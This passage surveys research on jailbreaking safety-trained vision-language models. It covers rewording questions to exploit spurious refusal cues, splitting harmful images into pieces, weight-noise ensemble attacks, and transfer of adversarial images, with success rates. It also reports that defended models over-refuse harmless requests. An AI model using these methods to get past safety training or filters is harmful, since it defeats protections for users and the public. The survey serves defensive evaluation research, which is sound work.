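Computing a new image against a defended model is still the kind of attack its developers had in mind. It is often easier to change the type of attack, for example by rewording the question or cutting the picture into pieces. LLaVA models trained on VLGuard refused nearly every harmful question in VLGuard's own test set, but they were very sensitive to rewording.

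### How refusal training can learn the wrong feature

Refusal training shows a model some questions to refuse and others to answer, and the loss falls once the model can tell the two groups apart. The loss is equally low whether the model recognizes harm or relies on an incidental feature of the examples. Suppose 80% of the harmless questions in a dataset begin with the same word, and only 5% of the harmful ones do. A model that answers only the questions that begin with this word will treat 80% of the harmless questions and 95% of the harmful ones correctly without understanding any of them. Researchers call such a link between an incidental feature and the right response a spurious correlation.

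A test set from the same source won't expose the shortcut, because its questions follow the same pattern. An attack from another family can expose it by keeping the harmful content and changing the incidental feature.

### Rewording the question

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts by counting the first words of VLGuard's questions. More than 80% of the questions paired with an ordinary answer begin with the same common question word. Questions that begin with "share" are all paired with refusals.

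Their attack rewords a harmful question to start with the common word and leaves the image unchanged. It requires no optimization, but the attacker has to know or guess which opening works. They allowed three rewordings per question and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced an unsafe answer. They also tested the reverse by rewording each harmless question once to begin with "share". The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. "Mixed" means that VLGuard was part of LLaVA's instruction tuning, and "post-hoc" means that the VLGuard training came afterwards.

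| Training | Harmful questions answered | The same, reworded | Harmless questions refused | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The 13B models were no safer, with success rates of 57.0% after mixed training and 69.2% after post-hoc training.

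Repeated tries help the attacker a great deal. A single rewording succeeded against the mixed 7B model in 29% of cases according to the paper's main text, or 24.7% according to a later table, and the success rate approached 90% as the number of tries grew. If each try had an independent 24.7% chance, at least one of three would succeed 57% of the time, close to the 55.0% that Chen and colleagues measured. A defender can therefore infer little from one refusal about whether the model will refuse the next rewording.

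Repeated attempts alone don't explain the result, because rewordings without the common opening stayed ineffective no matter how many the researchers tried. They also replaced single words in the question with a blank. Blanking the common opening made a refusal much more likely, while blanking "share" made it less likely. Blurring the image or adding noise barely changed any of the rates, so the shortcut lies in the text.

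The success rates are less certain. The judge, a smaller VLM called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checked only whether an answer addressed the question, and every relevant answer that wasn't a refusal counted as unsafe. Rewording a request to fit a particular opening can soften it, so a relevant answer may be harmless. A single rewording also raised the undefended model's rate, from 64.3% to 74.4%, but this was a much smaller increase than the trained model's. The shortcut is therefore real, though the 55.0% may overstate how much harmful content an attacker would get.

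The refusals of harmless questions don't depend on this judge, and they matter more for ordinary users. Even before any rewording, the mixed model refused 68.7% of harmless questions from SPA-VL, compared with 14.7% for the original LLaVA.

A LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, had different shortcuts from the VLGuard-trained models. The opening that made those models answer harmful questions made this one refuse harmless ones, raising its refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. A different, rare opening raised the attack success rate on harmful questions from about 12% to nearly 30% with one try and to over 60% with many. This is good evidence that the shortcuts come from the training data. The explanation of why particular words work is looser, though, because almost any effective word would fit one of its two versions. For VLGuard, the effective word is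 common in the answered questions, while for SPA-VL the researchers argue that a word works because the model has rarely seen it.

### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues propose to remove the refusals from the training data and to use machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behavior. Without a refusal to predict, the model has less reason to connect an opening word with refusing. They adapted two methods from text models. RMU minimizes

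$$\left\| M_\theta(x) - c\,v \right\|_2^2$$

where M_θ(x) stands for the model's internal vectors for a harmful question and answer x, v is a random vector and c sets its length. The training pushes the vectors for harmful text towards a meaningless target, much as circuit breaking turns them away from their original direction. NPO is DPO with only the rejected half, so it makes the harmful examples less probable than they were in the original model. Both methods need a second loss on ordinary examples, since the researchers found that unlearning alone often made the model unstable.

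RMU and NPO both did far better than supervised refusals after rewording, and the models lost little ability. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 77.0% with RMU and 77.3% with NPO. Even with a tenth of the harmful data, RMU kept the attack success rate after rewording to 22.1%, less than half the rate after mixed training.

Their advantage was smaller on two other benchmarks, again with three rewordings. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs questions with generated images, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 48.8% against mixed training and from 3.0% to 17.3% against RMU. On FigStep, which puts its text in the image, it rose from 0% to 20% against mixed training and from 4% to 10% against RMU.

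The unlearned models rarely refuse. With the original wording, the mixed model refused 99.8% of harmful questions, whereas RMU refused 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. The judge was told to class vague or nonsensical text as irrelevant, so some of these answers may resemble the gibberish that circuit breakers produce. An irrelevant answer is better than a harmful one, but it gives no explanation to a person who asks a borderline question for a good reason.

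The tests of the remedy were also easier than the test that exposed the problem. The researchers chose the opening words from the statistics of VLGuard's supervised data and reused them against the unlearned models, without searching for wordings that those models might be sensitive to. They also tried GCG, the optimized text suffix, which succeeded in 2.3% of cases against RMU and 5.5% against the mixed model. But they computed the suffix on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a single harmful example, and the paper describes no new search against each defended model. RMU is also similar to circuit breaking, and stronger attacks worked well on text models with circuit breakers, which is another reason for caution. Unlearning appears to fix the shortcut that Chen and colleagues found, but its resistance to an attacker who studies the unlearned model is unknown.

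### VLGuard against typographic and optimized images

VLGuard seems at first to hold up against the other attack families. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four VLMs on VLGuard and tested them with 200 HarmBench requests under several published attacks, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The first three attacks in the table put the harmful content into a drawn or generated picture, and the full version of HADES also optimizes pixels. The others rely on optimized pixels alone, and VisualAdv is the attack of Qi and colleagues. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent before and after VLGuard training.

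| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen-VL | MiniGPT-4-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 50.5 → 0 | 26.5 → 0 | 42.0 → 33.0 | 6.0 → 1.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 27.0 → 0 | 34.5 → 0 | 27.0 → 25.0 | 12.5 → 5.0 |
| HADES | 42.5 → 0 | 32.5 → 0 | 11.0 → 8.5 | 22.0 → 3.0 |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 58.5 → 0 | 33.5 → 0 | 13.0 → 8.5 | 27.5 → 2.0 |
| VisualAdv, 64/255 | 51.0 → 0 | 33.5 → 0 | 13.0 → 12.0 | 30.5 → 2.5 |
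| VisualAdv, no limit | 48.5 → 0 | 33.5 → 0 | 9.0 → 6.0 | 37.5 → 4.5 |
| ImgJP | 57.0 → 0 | 30.5 → 0 | 11.0 → 6.0 | 51.0 → 3.0 |
| AttackVLM | 62.5 → 0 | 25.0 → 0 | 7.5 → 2.5 | 44.0 → 0.5 |

On both LLaVA models, VLGuard stopped every attack in both groups. Yet Yin and colleagues had measured an 88% success rate for ImgJP against a VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two teams used different requests, judges and copies of the model, but the origin of the images is probably the most important difference. Weng, Xu and colleagues computed the VisualAdv and ImgJP images on other models, mostly versions of MiniGPT-4, without reference to VLGuard. Their results show that VLGuard stops stored images of this type but don't measure how well it stops re-optimized ones. AttackVLM estimates the target's gradient from many queries, so it could in principle adapt to a defense, but in the benchmark the researchers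 generate the attacks before applying the defenses.

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench don't have this limitation, since they never depended on the target's weights. The zero success rates on LLaVA are therefore better evidence of protection against these two attacks. On Qwen-VL, however, the protection was slight. FigStep still succeeded on 66 of 200 requests, down from 84. Weng, Xu and colleagues don't establish why the same 2,000 training images protected LLaVA so much better. Each model had its own fine-tuning script, so the cause could just as easily be a difference in training settings as a difference in what the models learned.

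A low attack success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. Undefended MiniGPT-4-7B gave a harmful answer to only 6% of the FigStep images, often because it mistook the task for a request to draw a picture. InstructBLIP tended to repeat the text in the image. The measured rate also depended on the judge. FigStep succeeded against undefended LLaVA-1.5 in 84.0% of cases according to GPT-4 but 50.5% according to the HarmBench classifier. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 also counted answers that only describe the harmful picture.

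A later benchmark, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), again found that VLGuard training helped greatly against some attacks and not at all against others. It cut the success rate of one attack, HIMRD, from 20.4% to 1.2%. For MML, which disguises drawn text with transformations such as mirroring, the rate rose from 0.9% to 1.7%. *OmniSafeBench-MM* treats this increase as a possible new weakness, but it is too small to be strong evidence of one.

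### The "safety paradox"

By late 2024, papers on attacking VLMs and papers on defending them both reported near-perfect results. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked how both could be so easy. They collected results for two unrelated methods, VLGuard training and AdaShield, which only adds a protective prompt. VLGuard training had stopped the FigStep attack completely on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and AdaShield had reduced its success rate from 95.7% to 0% on a version of MiniGPT-v2. When a prompt and a training method both reduce an attack's success rate to zero, a benchmark based on that attack can't show which protects better.

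One reason the rates are low is that the defended models refuse too much. When Guo and colleagues asked VLGuard-trained models to describe harmless images, the models often declined. They also refused many harmless text questions, although some of these referred to an image that was missing, and refusing those may be reasonable. *Safety Mirage* later partly explained the excess refusals, since a model that reacts to incidental features will refuse harmless inputs that share them.

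Keyword judges are another reason. In the simplest demonstration, the researchers told three undefended models to apologize after every answer. The measured attack success rate on FigStep dropped to nearly zero, although the instruction didn't tell the models to withhold anything. On MM-Vet, which contains only harmless questions, the same judge counted nearly every answer as a refusal. The accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen2-VL, fell only slightly.

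Guo and colleagues also compared a keyword judge with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement. The values were mostly negative or close to 0, which the researchers call chance agreement.

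This finding is less damaging than it sounds when successes are rare. Suppose two judges each flag 2 of 100 answers, with no overlap. They agree on 96 answers, and chance alone would give 96.08, so kappa is about -0.02. Yet both judges report a 2% success rate. A kappa near zero shows that the judges can't agree on which answers are harmful, but it doesn't show whether their overall rates differ.

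Some benchmarks barely test vision. Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, refused all but 0.7% of the questions in the VLSafe benchmark without seeing the images. Other benchmark items are questionable examples of harm. VLGuard's harmful questions include one that asks for the brand of a bottle of alcohol and whether it is expensive.

The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the benchmarks than of the defenses. A near-zero attack success rate on these benchmarks is easy to reach and doesn't distinguish a good defense from a prompt, or even from an apology. VLGuard still blocked nearly all FigStep attacks when Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 look for harmful content instead of refusal phrases. It also refused some requests unnecessarily, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Guo and colleagues predicted a cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark, defenses soon solve it completely,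 and researchers collect another.

### Dividing harmful content across images

Newer models with much more safety training have gaps of the same kind. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) cut harmful images into pieces and sent them as separate images with an unchanged question. They tested four models on 1,000 examples from the JailbreakV benchmark, along with 75 photographs of forbidden objects and 300 explicit or violent images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for the whole image and the most successful split.

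| Model | JailbreakV | Forbidden objects | Explicit or violent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8 → 41.9 | 9.3 → 37.3 | 3.0 → 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 → 45.6 | 14.6 → 44.0 | 5.3 → 39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.5 → 50.5 | 13.3 → 54.6 | 15.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17.8 → 62.9 | 15.3 → 70.6 | 14.0 → 67.0 |

Cutting an image into more pieces leaves less harmful content in each piece but makes the whole image harder to recognize. With the largest number of pieces, the attack's success rate against the two open models fell below 10%, because the models often gave nonsensical answers.

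Rashid and colleagues argue that instruction tuning teaches models to combine several images, while safety training uses whole images. They can't inspect the training data of GPT-5.2 or Gemini, so for those models this is an inference. Their best evidence is a controlled test on Llama-4-Scout with 500 harmful examples. Every input had three equal-sized pieces and the same total harmful content, and only the way that content was distributed varied. When it was all in one piece, the probability of a refusal relative to a compliant reply was about 83%. When it was spread over all three, the probability fell to about 44%, yet in over 90% of cases the model could still say what the pieces showed together. Each piece alone had a refusal probability of at most 14%, so the model combines some of the evidence of harm, but not enough to refuse reliably.

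The obvious countermeasure is a filter that detects the pieces and joins them before they reach the model. It reduced the best split's success rate on JailbreakV to 15.0% for Llama-4-Scout and 14.5% for Qwen3-VL, about the same as for whole images. The adaptive version of the attack uses the model's weights to get around this filter. It perturbs complete, harmless-looking pictures by up to 16/255 so that the vision encoder and projection layer turn them into nearly the same vectors as the pieces, which leaves the filter nothing to join. The success rates returned to 60.5% and 47.7%, respectively, about 95% of the rates without a filter. These images were much less effective against models other than the one used to make them.

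The adaptive attack was tested against a filter rather than a trained defense, but the result is also relevant to training. The attack combines two families, pixel perturbation and splitting, and a developer who had tested each separately could have missed the combination. Single-image attacks that also optimized pixels did much worse, with the best reaching 38.7% against Llama-4-Scout on JailbreakV.

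Rashid and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training. Their version of DPO takes each harmful image with its preferred and rejected answers, adds several split versions of the image, and averages the loss over all of them. Every version uses the same pair of answers, so the method needs no new human labels. They trained Llama-4-Scout on 1,000 examples from a different dataset and tested it on JailbreakV, including on splits not used in training.

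| Split | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Best split in the main test | 62.9 | 44.5 |
| Two unequal pieces, new ratio | 47.3 | 31.7 |
| Three unequal pieces, new ratio | 56.1 | 41.3 |
| Three pieces, cut in the other direction | 36.5 | 22.0 |

The reductions for unseen splits were 26% to 40% of the original rate, similar to the 29% for the best split. The model also wrongly refused only 1.4% of harmless requests with several images, up from 0.8%. So the training carried over to new ways of cutting an image, though most of the attacks still worked. But the "before" column is Llama-4-Scout without the extra safety training, and there is no control trained with ordinary DPO on the same 1,000 whole images, which might have achieved part of the gain.

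### What would show that training had generalized

No defense can train on every attack family, because attackers will keep inventing new ones, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss a defense because one new attack gets through. But a reworded question with the same image is not a new family, and anyone who trains a model to refuse harmful questions should expect users to phrase them differently. Rashid and colleagues propose that safety training cover every kind of input that the model's ordinary training has taught it to handle. This makes the task more manageable because developers know those kinds of input in advance, although there are many of them.

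Training can also protect against types of attack it didn't include. ADPO perturbs only images during training, yet it stopped nearly all text jailbreaks in its developers' tests. SafeMLLM, which trains on perturbed vectors, resisted text drawn in images. But these were all existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. The VLGuard results show that training can stop every stored attack and still fail once researchers have studied its data.

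A convincing test would leave an entire family of attacks out of training, then let attackers adapt attacks from that family to the finished model. If the defense was trained on drawn text and optimized images, for example, attackers might reword questions and keep whatever works. Their success rate should fall about as much as it does for the families used in training, and more than it does against a control model given the same amount of ordinary refusal training. The defended model should also answer harmless requests in the held-out format as often as before, which would rule out both blanket refusal and a lost ability to understand the input.

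Existing studies meet parts of this standard. The split-image training includes held-out splits and harmless controls, but the held-out inputs are from the same family as the training inputs. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests phrased as questions about an image with the same requests phrased as instructions to locate something in it. Models refused the instructions much less often. Fine-tuning improved refusals of both forms, including on a held-out set of 164 safety situations, and the study checked for excess refusals with 600 harmless items. However, the held-out set changes the subject of the requests. The test sets are also fixed, so the study doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the trained model.

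## Experiments with images made on another model

Attackers need a defended model's weights to compute a new image against it, and many developers keep those weights private. But developers often start from a public model, which attackers can download. Images computed on the public model usually fail against the private one, which makes the private model look robust. A 2025 attack on safety-trained versions of the VLM Qwen2-VL shows that the attacker's method can cause this failure. Once developers had retrained the vision encoder, images computed on the public model in the ordinary way never worked, but images designed to withstand changes in the weights worked most of the time.

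### Transfer between unrelated models

Adversarial images often transfer from one image classifier to another, and optimized text suffixes have transferred from open chatbots to commercial ones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for jailbreak images that transfer between VLMs. They used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built by combining six language models with three choices of vision encoder. The VLMs also differed in training data and in whether the language model had safety training, so the researchers could check which of these factors affects transfer.

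The researchers attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Each attack adjusted one universal image to raise the probability of harmful answers to a set of requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers by how much they would help someone achieve the harmful goal. The image always worked on the attacked model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. But it had little or no effect on any other VLM, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

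Attacking several models at once didn't make images transfer to other VLMs, though it helps with classifiers. The researchers optimized one image against eight VLMs together and repeated this with two other groups of eight. Each image broke all the models in its group and none outside it.

Qi and colleagues had calculated that an image can take vastly more values than a short text. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that this freedom lets the search find an image that suits exactly the models under attack, and that attacking eight models at once hardly narrows the choice. This would explain why breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that transferable images may exist and that a different optimization method might find them.

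None of this makes the VLMs robust, since every model that the researchers attacked directly gave way.

### Transfer between similar models

The exceptions are more relevant to trained defenses, because a defended model is usually a further-trained copy of a public one. In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used four VLMs that had started from identical weights. They made an attack image on the one trained on the least data and tried it on the other three, which were trained on the same data plus more. On those three, the share of harmful, useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

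Another experiment tested whether an image made to attack a VLM after one pass through its training data would also work on later versions of the same VLM. The image lost its effect as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model reached without an attack.

A third pair of VLMs also started from identical weights, but one had its projection layer and language model trained together from the start, while the other had its projection layer trained alone first. The image didn't transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how image vectors enter the language model.

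They then attacked groups of models very similar to the target. Transfer improved as the group grew from one to two to eight models, and with eight the image did almost as well on the target as a direct attack would. The only target that still resisted was the VLM with the separately trained projection. An attacker rarely has eight models that similar to a private one, but later researchers got the idea of simulating them from this result.

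Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why an earlier paper reported successful transfer. That paper introduced ImgJP, the attack Yin and colleagues later used to test VLGuard and SafeMLLM. Its developers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no success rates for the target models without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published example requests with no image, it produced nearly the same answer. The reported success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what they found across their own VLMs without an attack. A transfer rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the target complies without an attack.

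### Why images transfer worse than text

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) proposed an explanation that distinguishes attacks that change a model's input data from attacks that change its internal representations. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but they can use quite different vectors to produce them. A change to the input should therefore affect the models similarly, while a change to one model's vectors may have no meaningful effect on another model.

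Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w to get an output. The second uses transformed vectors and compensates in its weights:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Here Q is any invertible matrix. Since the outputs always agree, any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector δ to the representation changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ.

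Suppose the first network has weights (2, 1), and the second flips the sign of the representation's first coordinate, so that its weights are (-2, 1). The two networks give the same output for every input, but an attacker who adds (-1, 0) to the representation lowers the first network's output by 2 and raises the second's by 2.

If Q is a random rotation, the attack has the wrong sign half the time. Its average strength on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its strength on the first, where H is the number of coordinates. For H = 4,096, which is common in language models of this size, that ratio is 1.2%.

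Experiments on classifiers and language models fit the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed an image's pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that changed the internal vectors mostly didn't. In language models, vectors optimized on one model and placed before the prompt rarely worked on an independently developed model.

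Applying this proof to VLMs requires a further argument, because an image is also input data. If two VLMs computed the same function of pixels and text, the proof would predict that images transfer perfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that for the language model inside a VLM, text is the data and an image acts more like a change to the internal vectors. This explanation works only if different VLMs turn the same image into different vectors.

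They found evidence that this happens at the projection layer. For 100 small photographs, no two VLMs produced similar vectors just after the projection. When the researchers optimized those vectors directly instead of the pixels, the attack did transfer to other VLMs. In the same family of models, text suffixes optimized on two VLMs transferred to some of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the mathematical model is much simpler than a real VLM, but the experiment on the projected vectors gives good reason to think that the projection layer prevents much of the transfer.

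The theory also predicts when a private model should be vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets, one of which they describe as safety data. The resulting models had nearly parallel internal vectors, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. With these models, optimized vectors did transfer consistently. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with text prompts, which transferred better to fine-tuned versions of the model they were made on than to versions of other models. A private model may therefore be vulnerable if it was fine-tuned from a model the attacker can use.

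### Fine-tuning on the Multi-Image Safety data

The main test of this for VLMs concerns a form of refusal fine-tuning by Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They had found that training Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard made it more prone to refuse prompts with images in general. The trained model rejected 42% of a set of harmless instructions when they came with a blank white image, but 18% when they came alone.

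The Multi-Image Safety dataset has about 4,000 training examples, each with a question and two images. In some examples, each image is harmless alone but the two together suggest a harmful purpose, such as a camera and a bedroom. In the split-image study, by contrast, the images were pieces of one harmful picture. A larger VLM wrote the target answers, which contain a description of the images, then reasoning about what the request implies, then a safe response. Most explain the danger instead of giving a stock refusal.

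On the easier of two test sets with generated images, the training cut Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate from 90.0% to 1.7%. It also helped against other static attacks, cutting FigStep's success rate on InternVL2.5-8B from 38.8% to 0.6%. That model's average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.5% to 61.3%, but it became more likely to treat safe scenes as unsafe. In a benchmark that pairs the same question with safe and unsafe scenes, its accuracy on the safe scenes fell from 99.7% to 87.7%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method remains vulnerable to certain adversarial attacks, and these tests didn't include an image optimized against the trained model.

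### The Simulated Ensemble Attack

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on this data themselves and attacked the result. Their attacker has the public Qwen2-VL but no access to the fine-tuned version, even to send it test questions, and doesn't know how the developer trained it. The attacker has to produce one image in advance that works for many requests.

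An ordinary attack optimizes the image for the exact weights of the public model. Wang and colleagues instead add new random noise to the vision encoder's weights at every step, so the image has to work on many slightly different encoders. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{I}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta_0+\delta,\; I)\big]$$

where I is the image, θ₀ the public encoder's weights, δ the random noise and L a loss that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Adversarial training looks for weights that hold up under many changes to the image, and this attack looks for an image that holds up under many changes to the weights. The noisy encoders take the place of the similar models that Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked together.

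The noise makes the optimization less stable. To compensate, the attacker adds a sentence to the request that tells the model how to begin its answer.

Wang and colleagues made four safety-trained versions of each model by retraining different parts of it, and tested each version on 520 harmful requests. The first column for each model gives success rates (%) for the text alone. No image in the table had a limit on pixel changes.

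| Parts retrained | 7B: text | 7B: ordinary image | 7B: new attack | 2B: text | 2B: ordinary image | 2B: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (public model) | 15.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 2.3 | 43.1 | 93.1 | 7.9 | 52.2 | 98.9 |
| Language model, projection | 1.5 | 46.3 | 92.6 | 8.9 | 46.7 | 99.2 |
| Language model, encoder | 1.9 | 0.0 | 89.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
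| All | 1.9 | 0.0 | 86.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

The new attack succeeded in 86.54% of cases on the fully retrained 7B model and 96.41% on the fully retrained 2B model. Ordinary images succeeded in 0.00% of cases on these models, so an evaluator who tried only those might have concluded that the safety training had worked.

The table also helps explain the zeros. When only the language model was trained to respond safely, ordinary images still worked in about half the cases. Their success rate fell to zero only when the encoder changed too. The change in how the model encodes the image therefore explains much of the drop to zero, and the zeros don't show that the model learned to refuse despite the attack.

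Comparing the last row's 0.0% with 86.5% exaggerates the effect of the noise, because the new attack also uses the extra sentence. Wang and colleagues tested each part of the attack separately on the fully retrained 7B model.

| Success rate (%) | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Image made without weight noise | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Image made with weight noise | 17.7 | 86.5 |

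The sentence succeeded in 1.9% of cases, both alone and with the image without noise. The image with noise but without the sentence worked on about one request in six, far less often than the full attack, so most of the attack's success depends on having both the noise and the sentence.

A further comparison shows that the safety data helped little against the full attack. Wang and colleagues also retrained the whole 7B model on OmniAlign-V, a general dataset of questions and answers about images. The attack succeeded against that version in 91.2% of cases, less than five percentage points more than against the safety-trained one. The datasets differ greatly in size, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a useful defense to do much better than ordinary fine-tuning.

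### What counted as a success

An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the set opening phrase and none of the refusal phrases on a list. The extra sentence asks for that opening phrase, so the measure partly reflects whether the model follows an instruction about wording. The image clearly matters too, because the sentence alone almost never worked after safety training. But nobody checked whether the rest of the answer was harmful.

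The judge's reliance on a list of refusal phrases is a particular problem with this training data. In Ding and colleagues' test, the trained Qwen2-VL-7B gave reasoned warnings in 97.6% of cases and brief refusals in only 0.7%. If the attacked model opened its answer as instructed and then explained why the request was dangerous, it might use none of the listed phrases, and the judge would record a jailbreak. The 86.5% success rate could therefore overstate how often the attack obtained harmful help.

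With ordinary images, the measure can also miss harmful answers that don't begin with the set opening. After general fine-tuning of the 7B language model alone, ordinary images with changes limited to 16/255 produced that opening in only 3.5% of cases, yet the model failed to refuse 91.0% of the requests, compared with 45.4% without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the safety-trained models failed to refuse, so the 0.00% for those models doesn't rule out harmful answers with another opening.

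The researchers optimized the image on 50 of the 520 benchmark requests they used to test it. This small overlap matters less, because even if the attack succeeded on all 50, it would still have worked on about 85% of the other 470.

Their second test avoids most of these problems. They gave the fully retrained 7B model 1,225 text fragments chosen to provoke toxic continuations, along with the image but without the extra sentence. Two classifiers scored the continuations for several kinds of toxicity. The table gives the percentage of continuations that each classifier flagged for at least one kind.

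| Classifier | No attack | Ordinary image, no limit | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 5.35 | 0.92 | 49.46 |
| Perspective API | 15.11 | 8.18 | 58.18 |

The two classifiers give different toxicity rates for the model without an attack, but both show an increase of 43 or 44 percentage points with it. The adversarial image alone evidently changes what the safety-trained model writes. The ordinary image makes the continuations less toxic.

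This is the more convincing evidence that the weakness of the public model survived the training, but it is narrower than the headline figure. The attacker had first optimized the image to make toxic sentences probable, so the test is close to what the image was made for. Much of the increase is also in crude language. The Perspective API flagged profanity in 46% of the continuations but threats in only 3%. Continuing an offensive text offensively is a different failure from explaining how to commit a crime, the subject of the 520 requests.

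The attack puts no limit on pixel changes, so it suits a malicious user better than someone who plants an image for another person's assistant. The experiments don't show whether it works when pixel changes are kept small.

### How far the images carry

The weight noise helps only if the target is close to the public model. Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o, and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the family they had attacked. They also note that their fine-tuning datasets, with at most 205,000 examples, were small compared with those of some commercial developers. A much longer fine-tuning run might also weaken this attack, since transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments declined as training continued.

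Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim to have overcome this limit. They blame earlier failures on images that fit one model too closely, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had conjectured, so their method, UltraBreak, restricts the search. It rotates, scales and moves the image at random during optimization and penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. It also rewards answers with approximately the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The aim is to produce simple shapes that many models would interpret the same way.

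UltraBreak reports strong transfer from a single public model to VLMs from other families, and its targets also include three small commercial models. During optimization, it uses a sentence that tells the model how to begin, so a high success rate may again depend partly on the text. The target models are standard releases, so the results don't show how VLGuard, ADPO or robust encoders in particular would hold up. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that images can't transfer between unrelated VLMs.

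Results on commercial systems are hard to connect to training. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 52.8% success rate on commercial VLMs for an attack that combines a disguised request, an adversarial image and text designed to fool content filters.

Providers of such systems usually train the model to refuse, add a hidden prompt with safety instructions, and run separate filters on inputs and outputs. If an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. If an attack succeeds, it got past every layer, but when it has several parts, its success doesn't show how much the training contributed to the defense. To measure that, researchers would need to attack the same model before and after its safety training with the other safeguards switched off, which normally only the provider can do.

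### When a failed transfer attack is evidence of robustness

Retraining a model for any purpose can make attack images made on the earlier version stop working. Schaeffer and colleagues tested checkpoints that had no defense. On the attacked checkpoint, the image raised the score by about 57 points over the level without an attack. After two more passes through the same ordinary training data, it raised the score by about 10. If a developer had added a few refusals to that data and tested the same image again, its effect would have fallen by more than 80%, but nearly all of that drop would have come from the ordinary training rather than the refusals.

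Wang and colleagues' results also call for caution, because most of the drop in attack success happened without any safety data. On the public 7B model, ordinary attack images succeeded in 98.8% of cases even without the extra sentence. After general fine-tuning of the whole model, images made without weight noise succeeded in only 26.4% of cases with the sentence.

A failed transfer attack is informative when the same images still work on a suitable control. The developer could make this control by retraining the public model on harmless data, changing the same parts by about as much as the defense does. If the images work on the control but fail on the defended model, the safety training explains the failure. If they fail on both, the test shows only that the weights have changed.

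The attacker must also have made a serious attempt to get the images to transfer, which now means at least adding noise to the weights or attacking several related models together. Images made without these steps can have a 0% success rate on a model that a better-prepared image breaks easily. If a serious attempt fails on the defended model but succeeds on the control, that is good evidence of protection against people who have only the public model. For a developer who keeps the weights private, this may be the most important protection.

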